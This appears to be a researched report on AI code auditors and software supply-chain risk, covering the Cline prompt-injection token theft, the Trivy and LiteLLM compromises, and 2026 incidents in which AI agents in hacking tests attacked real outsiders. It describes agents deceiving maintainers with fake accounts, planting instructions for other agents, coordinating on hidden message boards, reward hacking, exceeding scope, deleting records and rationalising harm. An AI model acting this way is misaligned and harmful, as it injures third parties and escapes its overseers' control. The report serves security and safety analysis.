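Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, followed up several times, and got no useful answer. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes of Khan's public disclosure on 9 February. It also tried to revoke the publishing tokens, but on npm it deleted the wrong one and left the exposed token active. The next day an anonymous sender told Khan they had working tokens for npm and one of the extension stores. Khan passed the message on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old tokens.

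On 17 February, someone used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the only change apart from the version number was an instruction to also install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that Cline's users hadn't asked for. The package affected people who installed or updated the command-line program during the eight hours or so before Cline replaced it. The editor extension was untouched. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the package didn't start its background service (The Hacker News, 2026).

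#### How did the thief get the token?

Cline's post-mortem confirms that the flaw exposed the token, that Cline failed to revoke it, and that an unauthorised party used it. But it describes the route through the bot and the cache only as something an attacker could do, so it doesn't settle whether the token was obtained that way.

Other accounts vary in certainty. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had found. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent reconstruction, adds that the attacker spotted and used Khan's test material before Khan published the finding. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* qualifies the same story with "reportedly", and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method.

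The attacker probably got Cline's publishing token by tampering with the cache, and the circumstantial evidence for this is fairly strong. Khan found that Cline's nightly release jobs, which held the publishing tokens, had failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February, leaving the traces of a cache-attack tool that Khan had published earlier. The token used on 17 February was one that Cline had tried to revoke eight days before. Whether the attacker reached the cache by hijacking the model is less certain. Khan calls the bot the most obvious way in but says that the first step remains unclear.

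Rizwan concludes that giving a model a shell in a pipeline where it reads untrusted text amounts to giving every GitHub user that shell. A model that reviews code is exposed in the same way if strangers can trigger it, it can run commands, and its job shares a cache with the release job.

### Trivy and LiteLLM: a scanner that could read the publishing token

Trivy is a conventional open-source security scanner from Aqua Security, with no language model to hijack. Its compromise in March 2026 shows what any trusted scanner can reach, and an AI code auditor often runs in the same place with the same access.

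Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when attackers stole a privileged token through a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub pipeline. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy and to point 76 of the 77 version tags of the GitHub action that runs it at their own code. A tag is a label, usually a version number, for one saved state of the code, and someone with enough access can move it to another. Pipelines that requested the action by one of these tags ran the attackers' code even though their owners had changed nothing.

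An AI agent may have played a part in the first stage. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that in late February an account called hackerbot-claw ran its own code in the pipelines of five projects, including Trivy. According to StepSecurity (2026), the account described itself as an autonomous security research agent powered by Claude Opus 4.5. Aqua's timeline doesn't mention the account, and matching dates alone don't show that it was connected to the March attackers.

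The malicious action collected cloud keys, repository tokens and other secrets from the runner, sent them to the attackers, and then performed the normal scan, so its users saw the results they expected. Aqua removed the malicious files about three hours after the attack began, but the attackers got back in. On 22 March they published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

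#### From the scan to a LiteLLM release

LiteLLM is an open-source package that connects programs to many AI model providers, and its pipeline used Trivy for security scans. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives their understanding of how the attackers got from a scan to a release. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which held the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Those credentials were long-lived, so a thief could use them later. The pipeline also hadn't fixed which version of Trivy it used, and a compromised version ran during a scan. That version could read the publishing credentials, even though a scan doesn't need them.

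On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports early evidence that they uploaded these directly, bypassing the official pipeline. If so, the checks in that pipeline could not have stopped them. Both versions stole credentials from the machines that ran them. In the second, the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even for a program that didn't use LiteLLM.

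The Hacker News (2026) found in August that published accounts disagreed about how the releases reached PyPI. The threat-intelligence firm CloudSEK had reported that the compromised build published them itself. When asked, CloudSEK said that its evidence covers the theft of the credential, and LiteLLM's covers how it was used. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the releases to a token exposed through Trivy, which is consistent with a direct upload.

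#### What automatic updates added

LiteLLM says its malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counted more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's longer period fits the download count better. At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would account for at most about 68,000 downloads.

PyPI estimates, using the longer period, that 40 to 50% of installs took whatever version was newest, so nobody had to choose the malicious release to get it. Some people didn't know they used LiteLLM because it was a dependency of another package. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it specified exact versions. The download count is much higher than the number of people affected, since a single pipeline may download the same package many times a day.

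#### Who was affected

The clearest confirmed victim of the Trivy compromise is the European Commission. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concludes with high confidence that the attackers got one of the Commission's Amazon cloud keys through Trivy on 19 March. The Commission had received the compromised version through its normal software updates. Its security centre received the first alerts five days after the theft. The attackers took about 92 GB of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content, from a service that hosts websites for up to 71 clients, at least 29 of them other EU bodies. CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had altered any website.

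The Hacker News reports two more victims. The attackers used credentials taken in the Trivy attack to gain control of some of the security company Checkmarx's GitHub repositories, and they published malicious files in its name. The malicious LiteLLM versions affected Mercor. PyPI also links the Trivy attack to malicious releases of another package, telnyx.

The full scale is harder to establish because the published totals probably cover the wider campaign, including Trivy. Hudson Rock (2026) analysed a stolen archive of 433,909 files and attributed 118,829 sets of runner data to particular organisations. GitGuardian (2026) counts 2,488 of those organisations and attributes the archive to LiteLLM's 40 minutes. But CloudSEK's collection has almost the same number of files, and *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026) dates the thefts in CloudSEK's published list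 to the five days from 19 to 24 March. (GitGuardian also covers a separate LiteLLM compromise in October 2026, which no source has linked to this one.)

The figures also measure exposure, and a secret in the archive is no proof that anyone used it. They may also miss some affected organisations, because many sets of runner data contain working passwords but nothing to identify their owner. Some of these organisations will never receive a warning. Kurmi's breakdown suggests how easily such a theft can lead to more compromised software. It lists 320 organisations that lost Amazon cloud keys and 183 that lost personal GitHub tokens, some of which may allow changes to code.

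An AI code auditor with a shell in LiteLLM's shared environment could have read the same publishing credentials. The attackers had to compromise Trivy's maker to use its scanner, whereas a stranger may be able to hijack an AI reviewer with one pull request. But that usually gives the stranger access to only one project's runner, while the malicious Trivy ran in every pipeline that fetched it. With a hosted reviewer like CodeRabbit, however, a single pull request may expose a key that works for all its customers.

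### How far can one runner reach?

The numbers in this example are invented. A small team runs an AI reviewer on a runner that holds three credentials, each of which can change one package.

| Credential | Package it can change | Projects that depend on the package |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing token | A date library | 40,000 |
| Repository token | An editor plugin | 1,200 |
| Cloud key | A testing tool | 300 |

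The runner's reach is the number of different projects that depend on at least one of these packages. Adding the three figures gives 41,500, but this counts some projects more than once. Suppose 900 projects use both the library and the plugin, 200 use both the library and the testing tool, and 100 use both the plugin and the testing tool. These figures include 50 projects that use all three. The reach is then:

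40,000 + 1,200 + 300 − 900 − 200 − 100 + 50 = 40,350

The last step adds back the 50 projects that use all three, because the subtractions removed them completely.

Now the team moves the publishing token to a separate release job on another machine. The reviewer works as before, since it never needed to publish anything, and the reach falls to:

1,200 + 300 − 100 = 1,400

Moving one credential reduces the number of dependents the runner can reach by 96.5%. The runner can still reach 1,050 of the library's 40,000 dependents because they also use the plugin or the testing tool.

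The second figure is right only if the two jobs are really separate. If the release job loads files from a cache that the reviewer can write to, as Cline's did, a hijacked reviewer may still get the publishing token, which would return the reach to 40,350. The reach could also return to that figure if the repository token can change the library's source code, because the next official release might include the attacker's change.

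An attacker would at first hit only the projects within reach that install new versions immediately. If 45% of them do, the midpoint of PyPI's estimate for LiteLLM, a malicious release would quickly get to about 18,200 projects before the move and 630 after it. PyPI's estimate is a share of one package's installs, so it is only a rough guide to how other projects behave.

Both calculations cover only one round of attacks. If any of the 630 projects keeps its own publishing token where the malicious package can read it, the attacker can use that token to attack the project's dependents, much as the March attackers went from Trivy to LiteLLM.

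## Have AI agents attacked outside software without being told to?

In the main cases, between January and July 2026, agents running Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into third parties' real systems, or tried to, during hacking tests. In these tests, an agent has to break into a simulated system and bring back a hidden piece of data called a flag. The testers had reduced the models' safeguards and told the agents to attack something, but not the third parties' systems. None of these cases was a code audit, and no outsider hijacked the agents. One other case, at an Australian government website, started with a research question and no order to hack anything.

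Among AI code auditors, testers are most like these agents because they are also told to exploit flaws. The cases are weaker evidence about reviewers, which aren't told to do that.

### AISI: a malicious pull request and a fake reviewer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) describes 122 runs by seven models on the two ranges. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that stop deployed models from doing dangerous hacking tasks. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking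 during testing* (2026), AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted on the live internet in ways AISI had not approved. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The most serious run was an attempted supply-chain attack. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of it from AISI's technical paper. A Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub for terms from its exercise and found a public project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the test. It then opened a pull request that looked like a bug fix but contained malicious code. It needed a maintainer to merge the change, so it researched the maintainers, wrote to them under invented names, and created a second GitHub account to pose as another developer who had checked the code.

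The agent also targeted other people's AI agents. It hid instructions in an issue for any agent that sorted the project's bug reports, and left a fake bot message telling the next agent that the pull request had approval. Khan demonstrated the same kind of prompt injection on Cline's bot, but in this case an AI agent came up with the attack.

A member of the public who distrusted the code ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access, and warned everyone that it was malware. The agent denied this, edited its earlier posts to look harmless, had its second account vouch for the code, and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer still refused the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

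AISI's staff noticed on 28 July because the agent had used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, since AISI had no system for watching this test as it ran.

#### Why 17 against 2 is not a comparison of rates

Mythos 5 averaged 0.40 actions per run and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.06, a ratio of about seven to one. The ratio of their totals is more than eight to one, but the per-run comparison is fairer because Mythos 5 had 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35.

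Even that ratio means little, because the actions came in clusters. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, and both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run. An agent trying to get a pull request merged may create an account, send an email and post a false review, and each can count as a separate action.

Counting runs instead of actions avoids part of this problem. AISI attributes all 19 actions to these two models, so nine of the ten runs containing them must have been Mythos 5's. That is 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), against 1 of the other model's 35 (3%). If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty (Fisher's exact test).

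But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these, so one agent's decision could affect several runs. The runs in which AISI's prompt was misconfigured may also have been split unevenly between the two models. Mythos 5 may well be more likely to attack outsiders, but the test can't measure how much more likely. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs.

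#### How close was the test to real use?

AISI says the models are not commercially available in the configurations it tested. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, without the classifiers built into its sibling, Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that partners with access use the model without cyber safeguards.

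Finding flaws in code is a large part of defensive security, so some of these partners probably use Mythos 5 to audit code. They would run it without the filters, as AISI did, though they may restrict its network access much more tightly.

### OpenAI: from a package server to Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the live production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. This happened during ExploitGym, an internal hacking test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw.

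OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access. To let the agents install software, it gave them access to Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted itself. Artifactory could reach the internet, and OpenAI relied on it to use that access only to download packages. The agents found ways to make it send other requests for them.

This began during training on ordinary tasks, before the hacking test. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet on 8 May using Google Drive files it couldn't open. It tried to get them through the package server Artifactory and failed. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, and the server became a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents a shared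 credential that let them write files as well as download packages, so they didn't have to break in to leave notes.

The table shows how the incident developed.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory; in other runs, used strangers' exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw the message board and forbidden internet access |
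| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on Artifactory | OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI found the compromise, rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests |
| 8–9 July | Got back onto the internet and started a new message board | |
| 10 July | Found 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials and shared them | |
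| 11–13 July | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face production workers and downloaded four private code repositories | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI responded to an alert and began stopping the test |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

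The agents went to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold solutions to the test. The 14 credentials let them upload datasets as ordinary users. The Hugging Face machines that process uploaded datasets, called workers, had flaws that let a malicious dataset read secrets stored on them and then run code. The workers also held credentials for other internal systems. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together.

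An internal research model was responsible for most of the intrusion. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and one of them ran code on a worker. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol to customers, but these copies ran without cyber classifiers and with reduced safeguards. Some agents refused to join in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that read the message board and called the activity "clearly unethical".

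Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also describe a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, so OpenAI isn't the only source for the central claim.

#### What happened to the software supply chain?

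Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with public models or datasets. The company also checked its published packages and container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) and found them clean.

The agents got close to Hugging Face's source code. On 13 July they changed a private repository, opened a draft pull request and triggered the build pipeline, which ran code that contacted an outside address. The change was never merged or released. An agent with that much access could have tried to put malicious code into the company's software, but these agents were looking for test answers.

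AI agents tried something closer to a full supply-chain attack inside OpenAI. On 9 July an agent began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory stores copies of container images. It got the server to save an image the agent controlled under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted image could have received the agent's version and run it automatically. The agent was trying to get its assigned target to run the image so that it could run commands there and complete its task.

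OpenAI confirmed that the swap worked but found no evidence that another workload fetched or ran the poisoned copy. As in the Trivy compromise, the swap replaced the content behind an existing name, but this poisoned image existed only in OpenAI's internal store.

The agents also affected several other third parties on the way to Hugging Face. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) says the agents used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. The technical report also describes an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login. The agents took control of the application's container and attacked Hugging Face from there. Modal says its own platform remained secure.

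#### The missed warnings

OpenAI had three good chances to stop this before any code ran at Hugging Face. The first was in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found forbidden internet access. The second was on 27 June, when responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network, but the on-call staff advised that nobody had to stop the run.

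The third was on 5 July. Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory, and they took it offline. They replaced the server, blocked the flaw and removed the shared credential from new workloads, which happened to erase the message board. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July compromise didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The responders in June had identified the board before the attack, but the company didn't get that information to the people deciding whether to restart the tests.

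Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. When it published its account on 16 July, it had logged more than 17,000 events but still didn't know which model was behind them. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. On 20 July, nine days after the first command ran on a Hugging Face worker, the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

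OpenAI said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover activity on OpenAI's own network, but by then the victim had found, contained and publicly described the attack.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three attacks on real organisations across six runs. Anthropic reported a fourth in September. All four happened in test exercises built by the same outside partner.

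According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The models had their usual safety training but ran without cyber classifiers.

The incident most relevant to software supply chains involved Mythos 5. A document in the exercise told a fictional company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. Anyone who published a package under that name would control what those developers installed, so Mythos 5 published a malicious one on the real PyPI. To do so, it tried to get a phone number for an email account, looked for money to pay for one, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

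The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The scanner ran the package where it could reach the company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into one of the company's databases. CodeRabbit had made the same mistake with RuboCop. An AI code auditor that builds a project to test it is exposed in the same way.

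Claude Opus 4.7 did the worst damage to a single organisation. In four runs it had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and attacked that company instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. According to the September assessment, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which Anthropic hadn't mentioned in July.

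In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real. In the fourth, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task.

Anthropic's first review found the six runs among 141,006, a rate of about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor estimate of how often Claude attacks outsiders when it can, because Anthropic selected runs that could have had internet access, which such an attack requires, and doesn't say how many actually had it. The review also missed the transcripts that contained the January incident.

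Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found no other incidents as serious as the four already known. It also found those four again, which is some evidence that the search works. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that the models' own reasoning and recklessness had contributed.

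### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine was using a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The site blocked some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the blocks. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files.

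OpenAI says the information consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server. Nobody has published the agent's method or the contents of those files. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent's visits to three other government sites appeared entirely normal.

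This was also a test: ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes a statement from OpenAI that its models were answering questions about Australia during an internal evaluation. But the agent's task was to find information, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone asked it to attack a system. In that respect the case is closer to ordinary use than the hacking tests are. A code auditor can easily be refused access in a similar way, for example when it tries to download a private dependency.

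OpenAI found the breach on 11 August while reviewing its records for misbehaviour, 54 days after it happened. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox for vulnerability reports. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, informed the country's cyber-intelligence agency five days later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

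### Has it happened outside a test?

None of these attacks happened while a customer was using a product, and AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The hackerbot-claw account, which attacked several projects' pipelines in February, may be the closest case, but its owner may have told it to attack.

Attacks may be less common in ordinary use, because customers' agents rarely have instructions to break into anything, and most run with safeguards that these tests left out.

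Still, the lack of known cases is weak evidence, because most of the victims didn't notice. When Anthropic made its July disclosure, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. The Australian government also didn't notice. Hugging Face did, and so did the people who exposed the malicious pull request in AISI's test.

Anthropic and OpenAI found the other incidents by searching their own records, in one case about seven months after the attack. AISI has also reviewed around 40,000 of its old test transcripts, according to iTnews. A company that uses an AI code auditor could do the same only if it had kept a full record of the agent's actions, and it would need a reason to search that record.

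## Why did those agents leave their task, and would an audit provoke the same?

In the cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have investigated, the agents attacked outsiders to finish their assigned tasks. None of the three organisations found an agent pursuing a goal of its own. The causes they propose are unsolvable tasks, training that rewarded shortcuts, very long runs, and agents explaining away signs of harm in their reasoning. These causes overlap, and nobody has fully separated their effects.

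They also explain only why the agents tried, not how they reached real systems. Ciaran Martin, founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the openings differed from case to case, but he thinks the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

### Tasks with no solution

ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face intrusion, has 898 tasks. OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved, despite many attempts, and the test's creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

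That ratio is striking partly because an agent that solves its task quickly has no reason to ask for help, and one that stays stuck has more time to find the board. Still, the board began in May with ordinary training tasks that missing files had made impossible.

AISI's test had a similar fault. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its intended scope. But AISI also saw misconduct in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed, so an impossible task can't be the whole explanation.

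Whether an agent leaves its task also depends on the model. Anthropic later built a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Training that rewarded the wrong route

Reward hacking means succeeding at a task in a way its designers didn't intend. A model can learn to do this habitually through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only the final answer, a model that steals the answer gets the same score as one that works it out honestly.

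In the training records of the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found examples of agents getting around the limits of their tasks. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a flaw that let it write files to where the library was stored, got access to the original, and submitted a copy. Another agent had to give a social media post a specific update time, but the interface had no control for setting one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time. Both agents received a positive reward.

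According to OpenAI, cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, the agents also increasingly probed infrastructure they had no legitimate reason to touch. Most of the cheating was much milder, such as finding an answer on a public website or in a project's version history. OpenAI says it is hard to separate cheating from acceptable behavior because people often want an agent to find a shortcut. For example, a code auditor is doing its job well when it looks through a project's history for an earlier fix.

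This makes a believable case that training contributed. But OpenAI reconstructed the explanation afterwards from records, and it hasn't reported retraining a model without those rewards to see whether the behaviour disappears. Anthropic searched its own training for the source of Mythos 5's poor reasoning and found no single cause. The problem appeared in training runs but didn't become more common as they went on, and more training on aligned behaviour reduced it.

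### Persistence and long runs

OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed them, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and end up on the message board. Some were allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI allows in its products. Anthropic's runs were also long, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In a long run, the record of the model's work can also get too long, so the harness replaces it with a summary and the model continues from there. This step is called compaction. Any mistake in the summary then looks like an established fact to the model. In AISI's most serious run, the summary called the real maintainers of a public project "personas", as though the exercise's designers had invented them.

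### Replaying the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. They restarted the run from a compaction summary, at the point just before the model submitted its malicious code to the project.

They first corrected the misleading words in the summary and then added up to 16 clarifications. Some gave background, such as the fact that the agent was on the live public internet. In others, they stated outright that the maintainers were not authorised targets and that an attack would affect real people. In one, they explained that the attack wouldn't lead to the flag, because nothing in the exercise used the project's software.

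For each model, the researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225. Each replay lasted up to 50 turns. A simulator made up the results of the model's tool calls, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers counted an attack as continuing if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued in every replay. When the researchers instead stopped to ask it about the situation, about four clarifications were enough for it to usually answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It could evidently give the right answer when asked, but it didn't act accordingly during the task.

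An explicit ban worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the model's own notes, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30%, which is still too high for a model with hacking tools. However, an operator would normally put such a rule in the system or user prompt, where it might be more effective.

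Mythos 5 was the worst of the models tested, but six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack while saying, when asked, that it would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

#### Anthropic's version

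Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same run, and Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports the main figures. When Anthropic's researchers edited Mythos 5's notes to warn it, before the attack began, that its actions could harm real people, the share of replays in which it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

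Anthropic calls this "momentum". After several steps, the model's progress notes persuaded it that its approach was already sound.

The two teams intervened at different stages, which could explain why the 13% seems to clash with AISI's finding that 16 clarifications made no difference. AISI's replays began after the model had posted an issue containing hidden instructions for other people's AI agents, so they tested whether it would stop. Both results suggest that an operator should state the limits before the work starts, since facts that turn up halfway through may have little effect.

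The starting rate also varied by model. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports 83% for Mythos 5 and 0 to 13% for three other models replayed under similar conditions.

#### A hundred other scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the AISI run was an isolated case. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise and, for runs in which it did not, the main reason found in its reasoning.

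| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
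| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since a model that holds back because it can't create an account may go ahead when creating one is easier. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

The low rates for the newest Anthropic models are hard to interpret. These models often suspected that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, and a model that suspects this may behave better. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network, although the attacks went beyond its instructions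 either way.

### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

On one reading, Mythos 5 honestly mistook real systems for simulated ones. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and when it published a malicious package on PyPI, the prompt had told it they were. When Järviniemi and colleagues instructed it to investigate whether the maintainer in AISI's incident was real, it answered "simulated" every time, whereas the other models usually answered "real". Anthropic gave the same explanation for its incidents in July.

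On the other reading, Mythos 5 reached whichever conclusion let it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's CLAUDE.md file as a sign that the exercise's designers had planted the project, though plenty of human developers keep one for their coding agents. It sometimes argued that a proper exercise would never have it target a stranger, so this stranger had to be part of the exercise.

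It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as its attack went on, though nothing it saw along the way justified the change. The researchers had Opus 5 assess the new evidence in 25 of these runs. Opus 5 judged that the evidence pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and towards a link in only 1.

Anthropic abandoned its July explanation in September, after studying the PyPI incident in more depth. Its researchers took individual tool results from that run and showed them, without the rest of the run, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

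The second reading fits Mythos 5 better, mainly because it kept attacking in replays where, when asked, it said that this would harm a real person. But most of the evidence on both sides comes from the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, neither of which reliably shows why it acted. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found only weak evidence that its statements conflicted with its internal state.

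Two of Anthropic's other models went wrong in different ways. The internal research model checked whether the internet was real, decided it was on a replica of the entire internet, and stopped attacking when it realised its mistake. Stopping may have been luck, since it carried on in most of Anthropic's replays. Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed it was a permitted target, partly because it had the same name as the fictional company. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so a clear statement of scope might have prevented that incident.

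### Would an ordinary audit do the same?

Most audits differ from these tests in ways that should make an attack much less likely. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack. It also found that the cyber classifiers on Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The filter that checks Claude Code's actions when it runs unsupervised would have blocked two.

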